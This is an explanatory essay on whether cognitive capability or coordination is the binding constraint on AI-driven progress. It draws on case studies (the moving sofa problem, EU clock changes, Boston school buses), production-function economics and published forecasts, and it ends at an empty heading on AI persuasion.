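# Is intelligence the bottleneck? Telling a lack of cognitive capability from a lack of coordination in claims about AI progress

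## What it means to say that intelligence is, or is not, the bottleneck

Forecasts about artificial intelligence usually depend on what the forecaster thinks is holding progress back. Some forecasters think too few capable minds work on disease, energy or software, and that AI will supply more. Others think people already know what to do about many of their problems but don't do it, because they disagree, distrust one another or can't get permission. The question matters most for *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Machines that think well would bring such a change quickly only if a shortage of thinking is what holds progress back.

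In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo described a dinner where she and an AI lab employee disagreed on this question. Teslo trained in genomics and works on policy for clinical trials, which test drugs on people. The employee asked her, with what she took for pity, why she bothered. She answered that regulation and the laborious process of running trials will limit medicine more than ever in the age of AI, and that spending billions on faster laboratory research won't change that. She also brought up housing. Builders have had the technology for better homes for decades, yet homes cost more than ever, which she attributed to political will. The employee was incredulous. He told her that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive" and that it already beat professional debaters on a number of benchmarks (standard tests).

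This is a single anecdote, told by one of the two people in it. Teslo says the exchange is verbatim, and she has since added a note that she does not attribute the attitude to everyone, or even most people, in San Francisco's technology scene. The exchange is still useful because the lab employee did not deny that regulators and voters stand between an invention and its use. He claimed that a capable enough machine would persuade them. Both diners therefore accepted that someone has to approve an invention, but they disagreed about whether more intelligence would win that approval.

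### The terms

A *bottleneck*, or binding constraint, is the input that would raise the result most if it were increased while the others stayed fixed. In these terms, Teslo's claim about medicine is that faster trials and better rules would bring patients more new treatments than the same effort spent on cleverer drug design. Intelligence can still help when it is not the bottleneck, and in another essay, *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo writes that she is optimistic about AI designing better drug candidates. People arguing about whether intelligence is the bottleneck often end up arguing about whether it helps at all, which is a different question.

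Both diners used "intelligence" to mean *cognitive capability*, which is how well a reasoner, human or machine, solves problems with the information it is given. A chess program has a lot of it within chess. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "marginal returns to intelligence" for how much a result improves with a little more cognitive capability.

*Coordination* means getting several agents to act in ways that fit together, which includes agreeing, sharing information and keeping commitments. The writer Dror Poleg illustrates it with traffic. Suppose every car drove superbly, braking quickly and choosing good routes. If each car still served only its own passenger, it would cut through side streets and edge into crowded junctions whenever that saved a few minutes, and the jams would remain. Traffic might flow if all the cars obeyed one system that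 slowed some down and sent others on longer routes, but Poleg doubts whether passengers would put up with it.

An *institution* is a lasting set of rules and roles that governs who may know, decide, approve or do what. Drug regulators, school districts and companies are all institutions. They often get in the way, as they do in Teslo's story, but they also spare people from having to agree afresh every time. A reader replying to Poleg's traffic example argued that people consent to being coordinated when they join a firm, so the firm has less consent to win later.

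### A problem nobody could solve and a solution nobody could get adopted

In 1966 Leo Moser posed the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a hallway one unit wide. Quanta Magazine's *The Largest Sofa You Can Move Around a Corner* (2025) recounts the attempts to solve it. Within two years John Hammersley had found a shape like an old telephone, with an area of about 2.2074, and proved that no shape could exceed about 2.8284. In 1992 Joseph Gerver proposed a slightly larger and much more complicated shape, made of 18 pieces, with an area of about 2.2195. Mathematicians suspected that no larger shape was possible, but for three decades none of them could prove it.

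Jineon Baek eventually proved, in a 119-page paper, that no sofa can be larger than Gerver's. He invented a quantity that is never smaller than a sofa's area, equals the area for Gerver's sofa, and is much easier to maximise than area itself. He then showed that this quantity reaches its maximum at Gerver's sofa.

Cognitive capability was the bottleneck here, about as clearly as it ever is. Nobody was obstructing the work, finding the answer required no permit, and no one stood to lose by it. Institutions did play a small part, since Baek had trouble finding a doctoral adviser because nobody at his university felt they had the right expertise. But more willing advisers would not have supplied the missing idea.

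The European Union's clock changes are a contrasting case. Most Europeans change their clocks twice a year, and stopping would require no discovery. In 2018 the European Commission, which drafts EU law, proposed ending the practice. According to Dublin People's *Pressure mounts on EU to end daylight savings clock changes* (2025), the proposal followed a public consultation that drew 4.6 million responses, 84% of them in favour of abolition. People chose whether to respond, so this figure does not measure what Europeans in general wanted. The European Parliament endorsed the plan the next year, but it also needed approval from the Council, where the governments of the member states meet, and it stalled there.

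The EU's plan to scrap seasonal clock changes is still stuck. According to a note from the Council of the European Union, *Ongoing study on discontinuing seasonal time changes* (2026), progress stalled in 2019, and when Poland proposed a two-year trial of permanent summer time in 2025, the governments asked for more analysis. Consultants are now working through ten scenarios and should finish by the end of 2026. Lithuania hopes for a vote in June 2027, according to a Latvian news report, nra.lv's *Zināms, kad Eiropā beidzot notiks balsojums par pulksteņa grozīšanas atcelšanu* (2026). Euronews' *EU planned to scrap clock changes. Why are they still happening?* (2026) reported on 22 October that the clocks were due to go back again that Sunday.

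The request for more analysis may mean that the governments do lack some knowledge. The consultants are studying energy, transport, health and the effect of new time borders between neighbours, and a government could sincerely want to know about those before it votes. It could also want to delay the vote. But nra.lv describes the remaining dispute as being over whether to keep summer or winter time. Each government can learn from a good study how either choice would affect its own country. If two neighbours then prefer different times, they will have to bargain or live with a time difference at the border, and further study won't change that.

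### Boston's school buses, a case of both

Most real cases involve both a lack of cognitive capability and a lack of coordination. In Boston, the two constraints appeared one after the other in the same project, with the same people doing the thinking.

About half of Boston's 55,000 pupils rode a yellow bus to one of 125 schools. Planning the routes took ten people more than 3,000 hours, according to *2019 Edelman Finalist Boston Public Schools*, a summary from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. The school district held a competition for a better method, and a team from MIT won with an algorithm that took about 30 minutes and produced a plan 20% more efficient. The district used it in the summer of 2017, cut its bus fleet by 7% and saved nearly $5 million a year. Intelligence was the bottleneck here, because a better way of working out the routes was enough to improve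 them.

The same team then worked out new start times for every school. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the new timetable would have saved another $12 million a year. It would have cut the share of high school pupils starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6%, which the planners wanted because teenagers need the sleep. The share of elementary pupils leaving after 4 p.m. would have fallen from 33% to 15%. The timetable would also have changed the start time of 85% of the schools, typically by an hour.

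Parents strongly opposed the plan. The planners had counted fewer late finishes for young children as a gain, but an earlier finish can mean more childcare for working parents to pay for. GBH reported this objection in *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision To Change Start Times* (2017). The superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the plan that December, writing to families that it had disrupted their schedules more than the district intended.

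The district's consultation reached about 10,000 pupils, relatives and staff through 17 community meetings and other efforts, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). But the district had not shown families how their own days would change. A faster algorithm with the same goals would have met the same opposition from parents. A shrewder planner might have foreseen the revolt and proposed something milder, so more intelligence might have helped with the timetable too. Still, changing the timetable required thousands of households to go along with the plan, while a better plan was enough to improve the routes.

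### Constraints of neither kind

It would be a mistake to conclude that whatever intelligence does not hold back, coordination must. Plenty of constraints are neither.

Time is the simplest bottleneck other than intelligence and coordination. Clinical trials, Teslo's own example, are slow partly because a patient's body has to metabolise a drug and develop any side effects, which neither cleverer researchers nor a more obliging regulator can speed up. Francis Fukuyama makes a related point about manufacturing in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*. A designer builds a thing, watches it fail and changes the design, and Fukuyama doubts that any amount of intelligence can replace this trial and error with simulation. He also thinks material resources limit growth, quite apart from politics. *AI in 2030*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes a milder claim that by 2030 the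 physical parts of scientific research will probably have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts. It adds that this gap would give people strong incentives to speed up the physical parts.

AI depends on scarce physical inputs. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). For the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, the scarce input is a fast kind of memory. Epoch AI expects that shortage to ease by 2028 and the weaker performance of each Huawei chip to start to matter more. When one bottleneck is relieved, another typically takes over. Electricity is also short in places, and American firms face a wait of years for new power capacity, according to Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*.

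A physical shortage can have a political cause. The same Reuters analysis mentions Washington's restrictions on chips for China, and it quotes the head of the chipmaker Nvidia crediting China's advantage partly to looser regulation. Whether a shortage counts as physical or political therefore depends on how far ahead one looks. A data centre without power needs a power supply this month, but over ten years it may need somebody to approve a power line.

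### Why the difference matters

The price of a given level of performance from language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, has been falling fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level, and another of about 3-fold and 24-fold a year on two mathematics tests. Cheaper AI makes more thinking available, so it helps directly when a shortage of thinking holds up a result, as with the sofa. If the result is waiting for agreement or permission, cheaper AI can help only through some further step, and anyone who forecasts a large effect should explain that step. The same question comes up in AI safety, where AI developers have proposed to automate alignment research, the work of making AI systems act in people's interests. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, objects that structural barriers hold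 that research back more than a lack of intelligence does.

One candidate for the further step comes from Forethought, a research organisation, which thinks AI tools could soon help groups find deals that benefit everyone, work through disagreements and hold each other to account. Another is Poleg's suggestion that AI might monitor people and enforce rules at a scale no human institution could manage, though he leaves open whether that would be a dream or a nightmare. Fukuyama doubts that any such step exists in the cases he cares about. When an engineer from a leading AI firm suggested that advanced AI would bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries, he responded by listing the people who would still be in the way: residents who won't pay higher bills, workers who fear for their jobs, a finance minister with other priorities, and armed gangs who resell water. He writes that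 a machine might understand all of them perfectly and still have no way of overcoming them.

The lab employee at the dinner named persuasion as his candidate, and the evidence supports what he said about debaters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a debater or an AI, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, debaters moved people by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, AI raised more money for a children's charity than professional fundraisers did.

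For his forecast to come true, officials and neighbours must give their consent and then stand by it, but the experiments measured changes of opinion and small donations. Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The effect also faded. A follow-up in September 2026, after the dinner, found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, though the debaters and other human persuaders had no detectable effect left. The people they tried to persuade were paid volunteers in an online study, talking to a stranger about a policy they had no power over. A drug regulator has legal duties and colleagues to answer to, and the opponents of a housing scheme can use the same AI as the developer. Perhaps much stronger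 persuaders will overcome these obstacles.

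## How one scarce input limits total output

Suppose a project takes 100 days. People spend 30 of them thinking and the other 70 building, testing and waiting for signatures. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take 70 days, which is 1.43 times as fast, and no further improvement in the AI would shorten it.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in the 1960s to explain why adding processors speeds up a program only so far. If p is the share of the time that goes on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes, then

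speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p at 0.3, thinking ten times as fast gives a speedup of 1.37, and thinking infinitely fast gives 1.43, so almost all of the benefit comes from the first tenfold improvement. Raising p to 0.9 makes much more difference, giving speedups of 5.3 and 10 for the same two improvements. Work on the moving sofa problem was nearly all thinking, so Amdahl's law would hardly have limited how much a faster thinker could speed it up.

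The law assumes that the other 70 days stay as they are. In practice, good thinking can save some of them, because a chemist who can predict which experiments will fail doesn't have to run them. Economists use a formula that allows for this.

### How easily thinking replaces everything else

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Let C be cognition, K everything else the work needs, and Y the output. With equal weights on the two inputs, the standard version is

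Y = (½C^r + ½K^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

σ (sigma), the *elasticity of substitution*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to everything else, a firm that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of thinking to everything else by σ%. The formula is undefined when σ is exactly 1, so economists use the value it approaches as σ nears 1, which is the square root of C × K.

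Start with both inputs at 1, so that output is also 1. Then hold K at 1 and raise C.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output when C = 10 | Output when C = 100 | Output as C grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | approaches 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | no ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 2/(1/C + 1/K). With K fixed at 1, output is about 1.82 when C is 10, and it approaches 2 as C grows. This is Amdahl's law again, with thinking as half of the work. Whenever the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are *complements*, meaning that each is of limited use without the other, and the fixed input limits total output. At 1 or above there is no limit, although each extra unit of thinking still adds less than the one before.

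### Where the bottleneck goes next

The *shadow price* of an input is how much output would rise with one more unit of it, whether or not anyone can buy that unit. Hours of thought and building permits are measured in different units, so percentage changes are easier to compare. At the start of the example, 1% more of either input raises output by 0.5%. Once C has reached 10 while K stays the same, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, another 1% of C raises output by only 0.09% and another 1% of K raises it by 0.91%, so K is now the bottleneck.

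If a firm spends its money efficiently, and doubling every input doubles its output, then an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which 1% more of it would raise output. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to infer from AI laboratories' spending which inputs they lack. It also describes how a bottleneck can move within a laboratory. If training a model takes two processes and AI helps to improve only one, progress speeds up in a "growth spurt" until the other process accounts for nearly all of the cost, and then progress stalls. A spurt can also end because little is left to gain, as with code that already runs at half of its maximum efficiency and so can become at most twice as efficient.

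### When everything else grows too

The ceiling of 2 depends on K staying at 1. Suppose instead that more cognition also increases everything else, so that K = C^0.3. When C rises to 10, K roughly doubles and output reaches 3.33 instead of 1.82. When C rises to 100, output reaches 7.66 instead of 1.98. The inputs are still complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, but the ceiling is twice K, so it rises as K does.

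AI could increase K by earning money to pay for more laboratories and power stations, designing better robots, or helping people reach the agreements a project needs to proceed. Each of these takes time. If K needs ten years to catch up, output is 1.82 this year and 3.33 a decade from now. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the elasticity and still publish very different numbers. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to the weight that economists give to bottlenecks. That seems right, but much of the dispute is over the narrower question of how far and how soon the other inputs will respond to AI.

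### A model with the physical world held fixed

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, hold K fixed in their main case. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers whatever people can do remotely, and a physical sector. Surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court count as physical, however much thought they take, because somebody has to be there.

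They set the elasticity between the two sectors at 0.6. Nobody has measured that number, so they borrowed an estimate of how easily machines and workers replace each other in American manufacturing. Because 0.6 is below 1, adding intelligence eventually stops raising output. In one simulation, the stock of AI doubles every six months, and AI takes over every intelligence task within five years. Wages rise quickly and then level off. In another simulation, AI doubles every two years and the elasticity is 1.33. Wages fall before automation is complete, but afterwards they can grow without limit. Doubling physical capital raises the peak wage reached as automation proceeds.

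Returns to intelligence can saturate and still leave room for an enormous increase in output. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, the physical sector has a weight of 0.2, compared with 0.5 in the example above. With that weight and equal starting amounts of the two inputs, unlimited intelligence would multiply output by about 11 under their formula. They chose the weight to illustrate a pattern in wages and did not estimate it, so this figure is not a forecast.

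As evidence of saturation, they point out that information technology added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth, even at its height in the 1990s and 2000s. They also cite a 2024 American survey in which AI saved workers about 1.4% of their time, averaged over users and non-users. These figures fit their model but would also fit an economy where firms were slow to adopt a useful technology. The survey is also two years old, which is a long time in AI.

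### How much faster could research go?

Research might be expected to benefit most from cheap machine intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, which include microscopes as well as computers. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among these tasks as well as it can. Jones asks how much faster research would go if the machines improved. His main examples use an elasticity of 0.5 and assume that a third of the budget goes to machines and other non-labour costs.

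If every machine became infinitely good at what it already does, research would go 2.25 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, removing the third of the burden that machines carry makes research 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can then use the money it saves to hire people for the remaining tasks, which gives another factor of 1.5. But AI can't replace a particle accelerator or a building. If AI does only half of the machines' tasks, perfecting it makes research 1.44 times as fast.

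Research speeds up far more when AI also takes over work that people do now. If AI took over a quarter of the human tasks, and machines became infinitely productive at everything they did, research would go 4 times as fast. At 90% of the human tasks, it would go 225 times as fast. Jones defines transformative AI as a tenfold acceleration, which in this example requires AI to take over about half of the human tasks, even if machines are infinitely productive. If AI takes over more than that, machines can reach the tenfold mark with smaller productivity gains. They would have to become roughly 100 times as productive at 60% of the human tasks, but only about 10 times as productive at 80%.

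These numbers depend heavily on the elasticity, and Jones has better evidence for his than Kording and Marinescu have for theirs. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found complements in every field, with a median elasticity of about 0.5. But they compared different combinations of people, and a machine might combine with people differently. Jones also makes a rougher argument that his computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has improved far less.

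He expects the answer to vary by field. He accepts that a superintelligence could multiply progress enormously where nearly all the work is thinking, as in pure mathematics or software design, but he expects much less where experiments make up a large share of the work. Even a modest acceleration would matter over a long enough period. If productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, people would be about 50 times richer in 150 years than they are today.

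### Weak links in a whole economy

Faster research in a few fields need not make the whole economy grow much faster. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that when some industries become more productive and others don't, the slow ones take up a growing share of spending and hold back overall growth. Television sets and food became cheap, but people still wanted schools and hospitals, which remained labour-intensive and became relatively expensive. The economist Tyler Cowen has made the same argument about AI.

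The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay by Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang, illustrates the point with an economy that produces only opinion pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times as fast but does nothing for construction, the economy may only double in size. The table above gives almost the same answer, 1.98, for an elasticity of 0.5. According to a footnote, the exact number depends on how demand for the two products responds to prices and incomes. If people were happy to read more and build less, the gain would be larger.

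Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, calls the slow parts "weak links". The standard illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although its other parts worked. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. American growth has stayed at about 2% a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) asks whether anyone in 1970, told how cheap computing would become, would have predicted that growth would stay at 2%.

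This history doesn't settle the question, though, because computers took over only some tasks in that period. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculated that about 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950 but their existing machines had kept improving. Growth therefore came mostly from automating more tasks, and much less from improving the machines on tasks already automated. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate when each task was automated, a step they call "heroic". They also assumed an elasticity below 1.

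In their forecast, new ideas improve the machines, better machines take over more tasks, including research, and that automation produces more ideas. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, annual growth rises only to 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, which is impossible for real incomes. That acceleration comes only when machines have taken over the last of the weak links. The draft includes a warning that its numbers may change.

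Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy that automates all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth explodes within six years, because progress in one field helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if automation spreads fast enough. Jones and Tonetti also get an explosion if automation goes far enough, so the two teams disagree more about how quickly machines will take over the weak links than about whether weak links matter. Jones and Tonetti base their automation speeds on American industries since the 1950s, and Davidson and colleagues base theirs on recent trends in AI, but neither record includes an economy in which AI does most of the research.

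### Estimates for AI research itself

AI research deserves separate attention because of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. This research requires thinking, but also computing power to test ideas. If the two are complements, a million automated researchers in a laboratory could spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

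Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily computing power can replace researchers, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that decade, so a strong shift towards it would indicate that it replaces researchers well. In their first specification, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which means the two replace each other easily.

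In their second specification, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing power with the number of near-full-scale experiments it could support. A laboratory may need to test its ideas on something close to its largest model, and each such test takes more computing power as models grow. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

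The choice between these specifications determines whether better software alone could set off an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves itself at an ever faster rate. With an elasticity above 1, it could if research productivity grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. With an elasticity below 1, it could do so only if each improvement in algorithms made the next one easier to find, to a degree that Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Under that condition, human researchers alone could also have produced an explosion.

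We can't tell from the data which of the two specifications is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For most of them, nobody outside the company knows how much computing power went on research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what went on training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-full-scale experiments never changed, yet the second specification is supposed to measure the effect of changes in that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. The level of the ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but there is little reason to think it did.

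Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. They instead ask how much more research gets done when the AI that researchers use becomes slightly better, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers estimate that, with computing power held fixed, progress would keep accelerating by itself if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive.

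Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per index point. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive, and the index had risen by about 16 points since the company launched its coding agent. A 9% gain compounded 16 times is about a fourfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gains, which would make the true figure lower than 9%. But they also think the gain per point has been increasing, so it may have risen since the survey in April 2026.

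The calculation leaves out how K responds to better AI, which earns money that buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this response in their theory but not in their estimate, partly because they expect it to work more slowly. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each route could sustain an acceleration by itself: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for greater chip production. These figures are the researchers' judgements, but they suggest that Forethought thinks an acceleration is more likely to last if the supply of computing power can grow too.

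### What K is made of

These elasticities don't show what the other input consists of. Kording and Marinescu write that perfect intelligence would bring physical tools up to their "physical and institutional limits", and their equations treat both kinds of limit the same way. An elasticity of 0.5 could describe a laboratory short of robots, a drug trial waiting for patients' bodies to respond, or a railway that needs the consent of 40 landowners. In each case output can reach at most twice K. But while money can buy the laboratory more robots, it can't shorten a trial's five-year follow-up, and the landowners may refuse any offer.

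Agreement is also the input that these methods are most likely to miss. Whitfill and Wu need each input's price and Cunningham and colleagues need its share of spending, but agreement usually has neither. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues take from The Economist. In a laboratory's accounts, a data centre that never opened looks like a shortage of computing power, even though the missing input was the neighbours' agreement.

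Agreement might even become scarcer as cognition becomes more abundant. The Gradient quotes the writer Callum Williams as saying that an opponent of a building project could use GPT-4 to produce a 1,000-page objection in five minutes, and that somebody then has to answer it. Suppose, for illustration, that K shrinks slightly as C grows, so that K = C^−0.1. With an elasticity of 0.5, raising C from 1 to 10 increases output from 1 to 1.47, but raising C further to 100 reduces output to 1.25.

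## How bottleneck arguments about transformative AI are built

Someone who expects AI to change the world slowly usually reasons like this:

1. The outcome, say more cures or more homes, needs several inputs that replace one another poorly.
2. AI supplies one of them, cognitive capability.
3. Another input is scarce.
4. AI will not make that input much less scarce any time soon.
5. Therefore the outcome will come slowly.

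Someone who expects fast change can accept the first three premises word for word and replace the rest:

4. AI will soon supply more of the scarce input, or find a way to manage with less of it.
5. Therefore the outcome will come quickly.

So most of the disagreement is about premise 4. We can usually confirm that an input is scarce now, for example by counting pending permit applications, but we can't infer from an elasticity of substitution how long it will stay scarce. Premise 4 is a forecast of how institutions will respond to machines that may not exist yet, so there is much less evidence for it.

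People who expect slow change also have less to prove. They need to show only one bottleneck that AI can't overcome, while people who expect fast change must show that AI can overcome all of them.

### The case for slow change

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Tyler Cowen (2025) applies the argument to medicine. He supposes that AI produces good ideas for drugs ten times as fast. He writes that the rate of approval will be what matters until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, "gets its act together". He is optimistic about the models themselves.

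Cowen supports premise 4 mostly with claims about how organisations behave. Much of the economy consists of governments and subsidised industries, which he expects to adopt AI late or use it badly. He told someone who works in AI that sitting in on a faculty senate meeting would convince them. He also thinks people will hold back teams that include AI, because they can't take advantage of a model that is much cleverer than the last one. Electricity, he notes, arguably took up to forty years to spread. He expects AI to spread faster and guesses that it will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. He says this would make the world very different within a few decades, but after 30 years it would leave incomes only about 16% higher than without the extra growth.

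History is probably the best available evidence for premise 4. It shows how slowly organisations take up new tools such as electricity, but it is less informative about a technology that, unlike electricity, might do the organisations' work itself, such as drafting laws or running companies.

Dourado's 2023 essay *Heretical thoughts on AI* went through four large industries. In housing, land-use rules drive up costs in big cities, and he couldn't see how AI would change local politics. He had once expected the internet to break estate agents' hold on home sales, yet they still took nearly 6% of the price of most American homes. In energy, solar farms and power lines faced years of delay and lawsuits. In transport, the Biden administration had opposed cutting the crew of a freight train by even one person. In health care, the cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient,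 mostly because of what he called industry dysfunction.

Dourado accepts premise 4 because computers, the internet and smartphones had left all these obstacles in place. He thinks better models won't remove them either and that people will have to do so through ordinary politics, but he doesn't claim that the obstacles are permanent.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies build products with it. People and firms then decide whether to adopt the products, and use spreads gradually, a process called diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor think each stage has a speed limit and expect the large economic effects to take decades.

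Prospect magazine describes two of their examples. Hospitals have tried AI systems that predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, but these often fail in real use. Self-driving cars took longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. Both examples show that deployment takes time, but they don't show that the systems were capable enough and lacked something else. A better model might have handled the unusual situations.

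Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give a more general reason for premise 4 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They add that the limits should lie outside it, which makes their position partly a recommendation. For example, a hospital that requires a doctor to sign off on every AI diagnosis has deliberately created a bottleneck, which will last as long as people want it.

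Their argument covers only outcomes that depend on organisations adopting AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to change how it works. AI's harms could therefore arrive faster than its benefits.

### The case for fast change

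One of the most detailed arguments for fast change comes from Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from 2024. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then lists five factors that would limit even this "country of geniuses in a datacenter":

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones finish.
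- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead.
- Humans impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, for instance on how many transistors can work reliably in a given area of a chip.

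Amodei therefore accepts that AI supplies only one input and that others are scarce. He disagrees with Cowen about how long the scarcity will last. He writes that the other factors will heavily limit intelligence at first, but that over time intelligence "increasingly routes around" them, except for physical laws. For example, scientists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. AI might also help to improve the system of clinical trials, or to create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy.

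He makes the argument in most detail for biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. As evidence, he notes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, and that discoveries often come years after they became possible. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. From this he predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the 5 to 10 years after such an AI arrives.

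Some of this evidence points to an institutional bottleneck as much as to a shortage of intelligence. Amodei says that discoveries are often delayed for years because the scientific community doesn't support promising work, citing the inventor of mRNA vaccines as an example. A cleverer scientist with equally unhelpful funders might have waited just as long.

Amodei has a better answer to Cowen on clinical trials. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. By the usual statistical formula, the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Better drugs could therefore shrink trials without changing the rules. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators approved in nine months, though the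 pandemic also gave everyone a reason to hurry.

Amodei is less confident outside biology. He sees no strong reason to think AI will inherently favour peace or democracy, because both sides in a conflict can use it. He also observes that individuals adopt most health and consumer technologies, while those that stall, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. Cowen agrees with much of the essay, but in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* he considers human imperfections and institutional and legal constraints more binding than Amodei does. Some readers thought Amodei too cautious. A LessWrong commenter on *Machines of Loving Grace* saw no reason for AI progress to stop at about the level of the most capable humans.

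*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) places such views on a two-by-two chart. One axis is how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society, and the other is how seriously they take the bottlenecks between AI and its effects. People who take only the potential seriously expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously treat existing institutions as fixed and insist that AI adapt to them. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously and think too few others do.

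They put many AI chief executives in the first group, and link to Amodei's essay as an example. That seems unfair to Amodei, who lists the obstacles and discusses how long some of them might last. But the three are right that discussion tends to stop once someone names a bottleneck. For example, one person predicts that AI will cure nearly all diseases, and another ends the conversation by replying that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues call finding the bottleneck only the "starting point" of analysis. They would next ask whether drug testing could go faster, for instance by using computer simulations, and what prevents that. They want people to investigate premise 4 instead of assuming it.

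### Could AI persuade people to remove the obstacle?

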